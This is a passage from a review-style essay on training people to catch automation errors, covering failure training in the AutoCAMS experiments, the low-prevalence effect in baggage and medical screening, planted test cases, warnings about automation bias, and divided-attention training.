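The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 engineering students, is the largest on early failure and the only one with enough participants to support much of a conclusion about commission errors. However, the early failure came at the start of the working session, not in training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already described what must be the same experiment in *Misuse of automation*, at a conference in 2010. The two publications count as one piece of evidence because their sample, error counts and test statistics are identical.

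The students practised without the aid for about four hours and then had to pass a 45-minute test to take part. They used the version of the aid that also carries out repairs, and it made no errors during a short introduction. According to Reichenbach and colleagues, the experimenters told everyone that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them always to cross-check.

There were four groups of 22 people. The aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for only two of the groups. It then diagnosed either 5 faults correctly over half an hour, or 20 over two hours, before making the critical misdiagnosis. The experimenters had told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so nobody could guess that the session was about to end. The table shows how many people followed the critical misdiagnosis.

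| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 (9%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, an early failure reduced commission errors from 20% to 5%. Manzey and colleagues report that this difference is significant on a chi-squared test (p < 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, which is safer with counts this small, gives a p-value of about 0.05. The reduction is 16 percentage points, but the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 3 to 29 points.

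Nearly all of the difference comes from the half-hour sessions. In those sessions, the 22 people who experienced the early failure made no errors afterward, compared with six errors among those who didn't experience it (p ≈ 0.02). In the two-hour sessions, there were two errors with the early failure and three without it, which is no evidence of a benefit.

The table also doesn't establish that the protection wore off within two hours. More than half of the narrowing comes from people with no earlier failure, who made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5. If a run of successes makes people complacent, they should have made more. In groups of 22, chance could easily produce both this improvement and the rise from none to two in the other row. An experimenter would need about 760 people in each group to find out whether a difference between 14% and 9% is real.

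The early failure also affected checking in the two-hour groups, the only groups compared on this measure. When the aid's diagnosis was correct, people who had seen it fail opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. Neither group's checking changed significantly over the four blocks, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to accept or reject a diagnosis.

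Trust followed a different pattern. Participants rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. Ratings fell sharply after the early failure and were still low after five correct diagnoses. They then recovered slowly, and Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one failure. The second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

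So people came to trust the aid again but kept checking it. This is encouraging for training because it suggests that a failure can establish a habit of checking that doesn't depend on continued distrust. It is also another reason not to judge a course by trust ratings. In the experiment with 45 people, the differences in trust that the training had produced also disappeared during the test.

Manzey and colleagues also say that the persistent checking reduced the risk of commission errors, but their findings on checking and errors come from different groups. They compared checking in the two-hour groups, whose commission errors hardly differed. The large difference in errors was in the half-hour groups, which were not part of that comparison. Nobody has shown in the same people that a failure increased checking and that the extra checking then prevented errors.

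More checking could not have prevented all of the errors. Of the 11 people who followed the final false diagnosis, six had skipped part of the check and five had completed it. The simulation stopped as soon as they decided, and the experimenters asked what they had seen. Four of the five could not report it correctly. Three said that the flow of nitrogen had been normal, as the false diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower, which suggests that they had looked at the reading without taking it in. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

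The results also apply to training only by analogy. A failure during real work may make a stronger impression than one in a practice session, where trainees expect instructors to introduce failures on purpose. But a practice session leaves time to review the readings and show trainees which ones revealed the error, which participants in this experiment had to work out for themselves.

### Pilots and drivers

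Flight training already exposes people to emergencies in a simulator, but experiencing a failure is not always enough to understand it. In one study of autopilot training, trainees faced six scenarios in which they had to work out what had failed and choose an autopilot mode that still functioned. Those who had earlier explored the system for themselves, with guidance, were significantly more likely than the other groups to diagnose the failures correctly, and they chose the most suitable mode faster than the control group. However, trainees in these scenarios knew that something was wrong, whereas complacency is mainly a problem earlier, when nothing has yet prompted the person to look.

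Advocates of similar training for drivers want them to experience how a partly automated car behaves on ice or just before a collision, so that they learn when to trust the system and when to override it. They expect this to give drivers a more accurate mental model of what the car will do. But their argument is based mostly on the success of simulators in aviation, and the laboratory experiments on diagnostic aids support it only indirectly.

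The case for demonstrating failures in training is strongest when drivers can anticipate the failure. If lane keeping fails when snow covers the markings, one demonstration can teach drivers a rule they can apply on the road. Bansal and colleagues found that people could work with simple error boundaries of this kind. If the system occasionally misreads a road that looks normal, a demonstration shows drivers that failures happen but not when to expect them.

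Some of the Tesla users Nordhoff interviewed had sought experience with automation failures by testing new software releases. They presumably learned something, but testing on public roads put other people at risk. Training in a simulator or on a closed track avoids that risk, and it can also include failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

Specificity could be a particular problem for drivers. A partly automated car steers, keeps its distance from the car ahead and warns the driver to take over, and each of these functions can fail separately. A course in which drivers practise taking over after a warning teaches them to respond to the warning. By analogy with the AutoCAMS results, it might do little to prepare them for a car that drifts out of its lane without warning. That failure would need a separate exercise in which trainees have to notice the drift unaided.

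Better knowledge also might not change how drivers behave after a month. The drivers observed by Mueller and colleagues, who learned to get around the car's reminders, may have known that the system could fail. Failure training can correct a belief that the automation is infallible, but it is less clear that it can counter boredom or the appeal of a phone.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

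These findings seem to conflict with the statement in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey, who co-wrote that review, had worked on both of the 2008 experiments and knew their results. In 2012, he and his colleagues cited the review when they wrote that the value of practical experience with failures might be worth considering in training, so they evidently did not take its statement to mean that training is useless.

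The review's claim holds if "prevent" means eliminate. Two of the 44 people who had met an early failure still followed the next false diagnosis, and two of the 11 who had trained with missed faults still overlooked the first one in the test. But if the claim is that training makes no difference, the evidence on omission errors contradicts it. The review counts omissions as a result of automation bias, and among people who had all heard the same warning, training with missed faults cut omissions at the first failure from 80% to 18%. The experiment was small, but the effect was large, and monitoring also changed in a way that could plausibly explain it.

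The review's pessimism is harder to dismiss for commission errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment had too few of these errors to show an effect, and training with missed faults had no detectable effect on them. The fall from 20% to 5% in the 2012 experiment followed a failure in the working session, was borderline significant, and occurred mainly in the groups that worked for half an hour. An early false diagnosis probably reduces commission errors for a short time, but there is still little evidence that a training course can do the same.

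A direct test would expose one group to false diagnoses during practice, give another group only the warning, and record commission errors and checking in both. If the true error rates were 20% and 5%, about 75 people per group would be enough to detect the difference, by the calculation given earlier. The test would need about 150 people in total, compared with 88 in the 2012 experiment.

It is also unclear whether failure training makes people better at recognising errors or only more suspicious, because the published comparisons cover checking and responses to failures, not how often trainees rejected correct diagnoses. The difference matters little in AutoCAMS, where a complete check normally settles whether the aid is right and a suspicious user loses only the time spent checking. Radiologists and prescribing doctors often have no such conclusive check, so extra suspicion could also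 lead them to overrule the system when it is right.

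## How many failures to show, and how to keep the effect after training

Failure training has to exaggerate how often a system fails, or most trainees would see no failures. At work, trainees then find failures much rarer than in the course. Each correct output lowers their estimate of the error rate and gives them less reason to keep checking.

### How work undoes the lesson

Suppose a trainee remembers every case and estimates the error rate as before, at (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) after k errors in n cases. One failure in ten practice cases gives an estimate of 2 ÷ 12, or 16.7%. If the next 100 outputs at work are all correct, the estimate falls to 2 ÷ 112, or 1.8%. After 1,000 correct outputs, it falls to about 0.2%.

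| Failures in ten practice cases | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error rate after training | 8.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| After 100 correct outputs at work | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.6% |
| After 1,000 correct outputs at work | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Showing more failures only delays the decline. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile as long as the error rate was above 0.83%. The trainee's estimate drops below that after 109 correct outputs with no staged failure, 229 with one and 469 with three. Each extra failure therefore adds 120 checks, or four hours of work at two minutes a check. People who give recent outputs more weight stop checking sooner. Under the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05, an estimate of 16.7% falls below 0.83% after only 59 correct outputs.

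The trainee is right to check less if the system is as reliable as it seems. Checking less does harm when some of the apparently correct outputs were wrong and nobody noticed, or when the errors are concentrated in a rare kind of case.

### Teaching which situations produce errors

Trainees unlearn more slowly if they know where the system fails. The system in the earlier example errs on 8% of difficult cases, which make up a tenth of the total, and on 0.22% of easy ones. A trainee who saw one failure in ten difficult practice cases, and counts those cases separately, will see only about ten more in the next 100 outputs at work. Even if the system gets all ten right, the trainee's expected error rate for difficult cases is still 2 ÷ 22, or 9%. After that, errors will keep the estimate up as long as the trainee keeps checking difficult cases, because the chance of 100 in a row without an error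 is only about one in 4,000.

A model of memory points the same way. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, treat a person's expectation of an automated aid as a blend of remembered outcomes. The strength of each memory is

A = log(Σ tⱼ^(−d)) + noise,

where tⱼ is the time since the jth occurrence of the experience and d sets how fast memories fade. With d at 0.5, a failure 100 days ago contributes a tenth as much to the sum as one that happened yesterday. But the model also gives a memory more weight when the remembered situation resembles the present one. A staged failure on a noisy recording should therefore still influence the user when another noisy recording appears, because all the successes on clean recordings are a poorer match.

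Lebiere and colleagues tested the model on a search task in which people chose between two sources of help. An automated cue appeared at once but was right only 70% of the time, and a human commander's cue was always right but came five seconds late. The model's estimate of the automation's reliability was close to the ratings people gave after the same amount of experience. The automated cue gave people far more failures to remember than most systems in service do, so the model's predictions about rare failures are an extrapolation.

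Practice cases may not need to be realistic in other respects either. Schneier (2013), in *Training Baggage Screeners*, quotes the abstract of a psychology paper, *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval*, which predicts that people will judge uncertain cases more accurately after training on idealised examples than on the actual mix. It argues that people decide by recalling a few past cases, and that a few drawn at random from a messy set are often misleading. This would be a reason for instructors to show failures with a clear cause rather than a representative sample of the system's errors.

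### Why people miss rare errors

People can know that failures happen and still overlook one because it is rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), 12 observers looked for targets in artificial X-ray images of baggage. Each observer completed 2,000 trials in the condition where only 1% of the images contained a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, observers missed 30% of targets in that condition, compared with 7% when half of the images contained one. Radiologists and airport screeners show this low-prevalence effect too.

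Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation of the effect that involves two thresholds. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner. Someone checking an automated system's output for errors is in a similar position, although the error is usually a conflict between pieces of information rather than a shape in a picture.

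Making people take longer does not seem to help. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, describe an earlier attempt to give observers "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, which made them slower but no more accurate. Peltier and Becker instead showed observers which parts of a picture they had already searched. In the first experiment, accuracy (hits minus false alarms) rose from 50% to 64%. In the next two, which gave the feedback in other ways, it fell from 57% to 43% and from 49% to 32%, and in the fourth it hardly changed. Prompting people to complete the search apparently does not guarantee that they notice what they are looking at.

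### The cost of showing too many failures

Showing failures often in training may help people miss fewer errors, but it also makes them quicker to see an error where there is none. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier quotes the abstract of an experiment with simulated baggage in which observers raised more false alarms when 98% of the bags contained a target.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of the right dose. Suppose a user expects a share p of outputs to be wrong and considers a missed error R times as bad as a needless rejection. The best threshold, in standard deviations above the average suspiciousness of a correct output, is then

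d′/2 + ln[(1 − p) ÷ (R × p)] ÷ d′.

The table applies this to three users of a system that gets 10 of 1,000 outputs wrong. All three are equally good at telling wrong outputs from correct ones (d′ = 2), and missing an error actually does 30 times as much harm as rejecting a correct output.

| User | Errors caught (of 10) | Correct outputs rejected (of 990) | Total harm, in needless rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
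| Expects 1% errors and ignores the stakes | 1.0 | 0.5 | 271 |
| Expects 1% errors and weighs the stakes correctly | 6.6 | 55 | 158 |
| Expects 50% errors and ignores the stakes | 8.4 | 157 | 205 |

The first user knows exactly how reliable the system is but still misses nine errors in ten, because ignoring the stakes here means treating the two mistakes as equally bad. The third user badly misjudges the system's reliability but does less harm. A user who ignores the stakes would do best with a belief between these two, that the odds of an error are R times the true odds. Here those odds are 30 × 1/99, an error rate of 23%, or two to three failures in ten practice cases.

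The same failure rate would be far too high for someone who already weighs the stakes correctly. That person would come to expect 23% errors, apply the factor of 30 a second time, and reject more than half of the correct outputs. Instructors therefore can't choose a failure rate without knowing how seriously their trainees take a missed error. Explaining the stakes and giving the true error rate would be a more honest way to reach the same threshold, if trainees act on the explanation.

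Staged false alarms also risk causing a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms respond late to a real one or ignore it. Alarm researchers call this desensitisation. Lebiere and colleagues cite a study of anaesthesia in which staff ignored many alarms that they believed were false, and warn that operators may reject a system with many false alarms altogether. However, Wickens and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect among working air traffic controllers in 2009. Controllers can look at the traffic and judge for themselves whether an alert is real, which may protect them.

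False alarms are hard to avoid when real events are rare. If one case in 100 is a real event, an alarm that sounds for 95% of real events and 5% of uneventful cases will be genuine only 16% of the time it sounds. In a training course where half of the cases are real events, 95% of its alarms will be genuine. Trainees would leave the course trusting the alarm too much, and would be disappointed when about five in six alarms at work were false. A course that makes events more frequent should therefore tell trainees what proportion of alarms at work will be false.

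### Short bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe's group published seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker list them, including having two people search together, forcing slower responses, and adding frequent targets of another kind. Only one attempt helped people detect more of the rare targets. In it, the researchers inserted short bursts with many targets between long blocks with few targets and no feedback. During the bursts, they told observers after each trial whether they were right. Peltier and Becker note that false alarms also rose and that observers became no better at telling targets from other objects. The bursts had moved observers' threshold for reporting a target, as training course A did in the earlier example.

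The method also works with people trained for the job. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested 125 new screeners on five blocks of bags. Targets were rare in every block except the fourth, where half of the bags contained one. The screeners received feedback only in that block. They detected more targets in the fourth block, and according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the improvement carried over to the fifth.

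Caruso and colleagues attribute the carry-over to observers learning how many targets there were only during the burst. Observers base their estimate on the burst, so they keep expecting frequent targets afterwards. If they also received accurate feedback during the rare-target blocks, they would learn how rare targets really are. Several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review fit this account. In one on road hazards and another on identifying abnormal blood cells, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback.

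Feedback on real cases can therefore weaken the effect of the burst. A supervisor who accurately tells a reviewer every day that all the outputs were correct also teaches the reviewer not to expect errors. Users still need feedback to learn where the system fails, so withholding it would be a poor remedy. It might be better to report misses in detail without dwelling on the long run of uneventful cases.

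Some researchers have gone further and given false feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which Schwark and colleagues told observers that they had missed targets in some images that contained none. The observers then detected more of the rare targets. When Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a mammography task, people became too ready to report a cancer. Such deception would be hard to defend at work, and staff who discovered it might stop believing accurate feedback too.

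A burst is less deceptive, since each target is real within the exercise, but it still works by making people expect too many targets. Instructors could tell trainees that the burst exaggerates how common targets are, but it is uncertain whether this would weaken the effect. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that people's expectations about target frequency affect a search differently when they come from experience than when they come from instructions.

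### Planted test cases

An employer can scatter the extra targets through the ordinary work instead of presenting them in a burst. Airport security in many countries does this with Threat Image Projection, which Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The system inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fake. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training. Earlier research found that detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. The performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily check how much the system helps or which settings work best.

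Becker and colleagues tested the principle with students searching for letters. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. They also completed a similar block with 50 extra displays. For half of the students, the extra displays were scattered among the others, and each contained a T, which the computer circled after the student answered. The other half saw the 50 extra displays, 25 of which contained a T, in a single burst. Students detected more of the real targets in the block with extra displays, and scattering these worked about as well as grouping them.

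Later experiments used two targets, T and O, and planted one more often than the other. Detection of real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in the eye-tracking experiment, with 32 students, and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the last experiment, with 81 students. Much of the gain came from people's eyes being drawn towards shapes that resembled the frequently planted target. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, although they inspected about the same number of items before giving up.

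This also explains the method's main weakness. When all the planted cases contained one of the two letters, students did not get any better at finding the other. That letter had become rarer, because the 50 extra displays reduced its share of the total from 10% to 7.5%. Planted cases could therefore leave staff no better, or even worse, at finding kinds of errors that were not planted. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an older experiment on weapon searches with a similar result. Its 16 volunteers became more efficient at spotting knives, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of other sizes. Planting several kinds of weapon, such as guns, knives and bombs, might make people more alert to weapons in general, but Becker and colleagues leave this to future research.

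Becker and colleagues interpret the gain as better discrimination because false alarms did not increase. This is uncertain because students raised false alarms in only 1% to 2% of the displays without a target, and a lower threshold for reporting a target could have produced the gain with very little change in that rate. If the false alarm rate was initially 1.0%, a threshold shift large enough to raise detection from 68.7% to 74.4% would have raised false alarms only to about 1.5%, or less than one extra false alarm per student. The eye-tracking results are better evidence that the search itself improved. The researchers acknowledge that they could not calculate d′ and that a harder task would settle the matter.

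The experiments also used a much higher proportion of planted targets than most workplaces could practically use. In the first experiment, planting raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. About three in 1,000 breast screening cases are cancers, so a clinic would have to add about 330 planted scans to every 1,000 real ones to reach 25%. Adding one planted scan per 100 real ones would raise the share only to about 1.3%, and these experiments do not show whether such a small increase helps.

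Other tests of planted cases have been less encouraging. The full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* states that inserting such cases "does not improve sensitivity over double screening", in which two people examine each image. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, Paavola and Moore (2025) studied a task more like lifeguarding, where people watch a changing scene for rare events. Adding a second task with probes reduced the difference in detection between rare and frequent targets, but it did so because people missed more of the frequent ones. A smaller low-prevalence effect is therefore not a benefit in itself, and researchers need to report how many rare targets people found.

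Scores on planted cases can also mislead. If staff learn to recognise planted cases, perhaps because the library is small or the images look artificial, their scores will overstate how well they find real errors. Someone who recognises a third of the errors as planted and finds 60% of the others will score 73%. Scores also vary by chance. Suppose a screener who has an 80% chance of finding each threat meets 30 planted ones a month and must take remedial training after scoring below 70%. The screener has a 6% chance of failing in any one month, and about a 53% chance of failing at least once in a year.

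An employer could use the same method with people who review AI output, planting errors like those the AI system makes and revealing each one after the reviewer has decided. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, described earlier, shows that planting errors is practical, at least for measuring supervision. But the test did not compare reviewers who had received feedback on planted errors with reviewers who had not, so we can't tell from it whether the method works as training.

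A system that plants errors in real work has to withdraw every one the reviewer accepts, and the planted output must not replace advice the reviewer needed. Baggage screening hardly needs this safeguard, because a fictitious gun can't hurt anyone if the screener misses it, but a planted dosage error can hurt a patient if the prescription goes through. Putting practice cases in a separate queue avoids the danger, but reviewers then know when to be on their guard.

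### Returning to manual control

Periodic manual control requires no staged failures. In the study by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy described earlier, ten minutes of it improved people's detection of failures afterwards, perhaps by breaking a routine. It may also help by briefly making participants deal with malfunctions more often. Automation that is 87.5% reliable leaves them two of every 16 malfunctions to catch, while under manual control they have to deal with all 16. If this explanation is right, manual control would help less in a system where malfunctions are rare, because ten minutes at the controls would usually pass without one.

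People lose the automation's help while they work manually. The participants had worked for 40 minutes before they took over, so repeating the cycle would mean manual work for ten minutes in every 50, or 20% of the time. Fewer or shorter interruptions might be enough, but it's impossible to tell how long the benefit lasts from one interruption in a short experiment. The person may also misunderstand what the system was doing at each handover. Giving manual work only to people whose detection of failures has fallen, as the study did in one group, would reduce both problems, but an employer would first need to measure detection, for example by planting failures.

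### Refresher sessions

The effects of practice can last beyond a single session. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) analysed how 803 people using an app classified pictures of skin as melanoma or harmless moles. Each block contained 80 pictures, with melanoma in 50% or 20% of them, and people received either full feedback or none. When people received feedback, they were more reluctant to report melanoma and missed more cases in the blocks where it was less common. Centaur Labs' *Just published*, a summary from the company that makes the app, reports that a block with feedback could still affect people's decisions days later.

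This is encouraging for short refreshers, but it also means a badly designed one could do harm. A refresher with realistic failure rates and full feedback would remind staff how rare failures are and could make them miss more. Even a 20% rate made people more cautious about reporting melanoma than a 50% rate did, and most systems fail far less often than 20% of the time.

Experience also soon outweighs refreshers whose only purpose is to make failures seem more frequent. For the ideal learner, another ten practice cases with one failure would extend checking by only 110 outputs, so someone who handles 50 outputs a day would need such a session about every two days. Refreshers make more sense when they teach something that ordinary work does not, such as a failure the system has produced elsewhere or a weakness introduced by a software update. Staff who have never seen that kind of failure,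 or last saw it months ago, have the most to gain from an example.

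## Training by warning, explanation and practice in dividing attention

Staging failures takes time and equipment, so employers often just warn people that the automation can be wrong. They can also explain how it works, or have people practise dividing their attention between tasks. To catch an error, a user has to believe that errors happen, know what evidence would reveal one, and look at that evidence in time. A warning mostly addresses the belief, which many users already hold, so its effect is limited.

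### Telling people about automation bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared three kinds of instruction in an experiment they published in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the figures. In a flight simulation, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They kept a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. An automated aid announced these events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six of them and gave six wrong recommendations. The experimenters told everyone that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

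Some students were instructed that they could check the aid's directives, and others that they must. The rest were also told that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. If the groups were equal in size, each had 32 crews, counting a student working alone as a crew.

| Instruction | Commission errors (of 6) | Omission errors (of 6) |
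|---|---|---|
| Could check directives | 3.84 (64%) | No significant difference between groups; average 1.85 (31%) |
| Must check directives | 3.31 (55%) | |
| Must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 (43%) | |

Participants given the explanation made about a third fewer commission errors than those given the ordinary instruction. The test statistic in the NASA report is too large for the reported standard deviations, but a recalculation from those standard deviations still gives a significant difference among the groups (p ≈ 0.03). The reduction was 1.25 errors (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.1). Skitka also reports that the explanation worked better than the bare order to check, but by the same recalculation that difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14), so the order to check may account for part of the reduction.

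Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, which made no difference. The word appeared whether a directive was right or wrong, so crews couldn't use it to tell which ones needed checking.

The instructions may have affected only commission errors because people who have learned to compare directives with the gauges can do so whenever a directive appears. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing reminds them to look, so they have to keep checking the gauges while busy with something else. The experimenters had told the students who heard about omission errors to monitor the system even without a prompt, but those students still missed as many events as the others.

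An earlier experiment in the NASA report suggests that people made these errors without believing the aid was infallible. Eighty students did the same tasks, half of them with the aid. Those who had it estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Most of them underestimated it, so a lower opinion of the aid would have been even less accurate. Yet they made an average of 3.92 of 6 possible commission errors, and they missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students without the aid.

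Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). But checking more could have led them to that belief, because people who check more also discover more errors. Commission errors correlated more strongly with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map (0.66).

### Why later accounts disagree

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, write that students who had heard about automation bias performed better than the control group, which is true of commission errors but not of omission errors. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, list training about automation bias among the interventions that have had little success. They cite a different experiment, by Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell (2001), in which neither training about automation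 bias nor a prompt to verify had a detectable effect on professional two-person aircrews.

Explaining automation bias has reduced one kind of error in students but not in professionals. The pilots may already have known what the training told them, or a short explanation may have had less effect in their more realistic cockpit. Lyell and colleagues say that both this training and failure training have had "little success". That is fair for explanation but too harsh for failure training, since trainees who had encountered false diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly.

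Lyell and colleagues' own experiment shows how many errors people make despite a warning. They had 120 medical students prescribe drugs for nine simulated patients, three with correct computer alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with none. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check them against a drug reference built into the system. When the system failed to flag a dangerous prescription, the students missed it in 78% of cases, compared with 49% when they had no alerts. They also left out a safe drug in 64% of the cases where a false alert warned against it, compared with 7% without alerts.

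Since every student received the warning, we can't tell from the experiment whether it helped. The warning also understated the problem, because the alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them. A student who believed the warning would have had reason to check less than the task required.

### A warning in a hiring task

Kupfer and colleagues compared people with and without a warning. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played recruiters using a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job. They chose the best five, then did the same for a second job, with up to ten minutes for each. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

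The 28 people in the control group read only a description of the dashboard. Another 33 also read that an algorithm had extracted the applicants' details and compared them with the job requirements, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should check all relevant information before deciding. The remaining 32 read instead that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the ratings. They also expected to answer questions about their reasons afterwards.

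| | Control | Warned about errors | Told of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning led people to open more pages, but the difference in detailed pages was significant only for the first job. During that job, however, the warned group spent an average of 121 seconds on the applicants' overview pages, compared with 234 for the control group. Unless one of these figures is a misprint, the warned participants opened more pages without spending more time on them overall.

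For the second job, the warning significantly increased only the use of transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Warned participants spent 32 seconds on these, compared with 15 in the control group. But the transcripts contained answers to a personality questionnaire, and the dashboard's errors showed up on other pages. The warning had told people to check everything relevant but not where errors were likely to be, and some of their extra effort went into reading transcripts that didn't reveal the errors.

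The warning had no significant effect on the choices. This is only weak evidence that the warning was useless, because the control group already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants and had little room to improve. For the first job, the results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.7 applicants, which would have closed most of the gap to a perfect score. Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages chose better (correlations of 0.49 and 0.34), but this might be because more careful people do both.

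Warned participants also rated their own decisions higher than the control group did (4.26 out of 5 versus 3.72). Two of the four questions were about whether they had checked the information, so part of the difference may reflect their effort. An employer who judged the training by these ratings would think it more effective than the participants' choices justify.

Telling people they were responsible had even less effect. They were more likely than the control group to say they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible, but the records show no significant increase in checking. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers using airline-type cockpits, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. That comparison was made after the fact, and conscientious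 pilots may have been more careful whatever anyone told them. The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there, so an instructor can't find out how well people checked just by asking them.

### Teaching how the system works

A general warning makes people more doubtful of all of a system's outputs, as course A did in the earlier example. Teaching them how the system works can make them more doubtful of only particular outputs, as course B did.

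The hiring dashboard, for example, underrated one applicant because it did not recognise the academic degree "Magister". A recruiter who knows that the software looks for certain titles can predict this error and look first at applicants with foreign or unusual degrees. That recruiter has no special reason to doubt a low rating for someone with a common degree. A recruiter who knows only that errors occur would have to go through three detailed pages for each of the ten applicants.

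People can also learn from an explanation what the absence of an alert means. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study watched a video of the alerts working correctly, but nobody told them which kinds of prescribing error the system checked for. When no alert appeared, they couldn't know whether the system had checked a drug's dose and found it safe or hadn't checked it at all. With a list of what the software checks, they would have known which was true and where to spend their time with the drug reference.

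These students also overrode correct alerts in 8% of the relevant cases, often explaining that the patient regularly took the drug or needed it for a particular condition. Neither reason shows that the drug is safe to take with the patient's other drugs. More suspicion of the alerts would presumably have led to more of these mistakes. The students lacked a way to decide whether a given alert was right.

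An explanation can also show users which sources share a weakness with the automation and so can't confirm its output. Unlike a list of past errors, this knowledge helps with failures the system has never produced before.

But knowing how to check is not enough. Some of the AutoCAMS students opened the right readings and still followed a false diagnosis. An explanation helps most once a person has started to examine an output critically.

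### Practising how to divide attention

Complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks, so another approach is to train how they divide their attention. In variable-priority training, the trainee does all the tasks at once, but the instructor changes which one matters most. In the flight simulation, a trainee might concentrate on the gauges for one practice run, on tracking for the next, and on both equally after that. Scores after each run show how much performance improves on one task and worsens on the other.

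In ordinary practice, trainees can find a tolerable way to divide their attention early and never try another. This may be why 30 or 60 minutes of practice made no difference in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. Changing the priorities during training forces trainees to try several ways, and they may discover that they can watch the gauges more closely without doing much worse on the other tasks.

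People could detect many more malfunctions while taking little extra time from their other tasks. In the 1993 experiments, a malfunction stayed visible for 10 seconds. Someone who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds will see 33% of the malfunctions, and someone who glances every 12 seconds will see 83%, assuming that each glance is enough to notice a pointer out of place. These figures are close to the detection rates of the groups with constant and variable reliability (33% and 82%, respectively). If a glance takes one second, glancing every 12 seconds uses about 8% of the person's time, compared with 3% for glancing every 30 seconds.

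In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than students without it, which also suggests that people have spare attention.

In a 2000 conference paper, Metzger, Duley, Abbas and Parasuraman applied variable-priority training to complacency and used both performance and eye movements to assess it. If the training works by changing how people divide their attention, trainees should look at the gauges more often and detect more failures. More glances without better detection would suggest that trainees were not taking in what they looked at. If detection improved without more glances, they might have learned to time their glances or to recognise a fault faster. One conference paper is limited evidence for the method, and the strongest argument for it is still that complacency depends so heavily on workload.

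A test of attention training would also need a group that is only told how often to check the automation. The instructions in the 1993 experiments told people to focus on the other tasks, so part of the training's benefit might come from removing that instruction. But in Skitka's experiment, telling people to keep monitoring did not reduce omission errors, which suggests that people may need practice to keep monitoring when they are busy. The training is less useful for someone watching a single dull display, who has enough attention for the task but loses focus out of boredom.

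### Causes that training leaves in place

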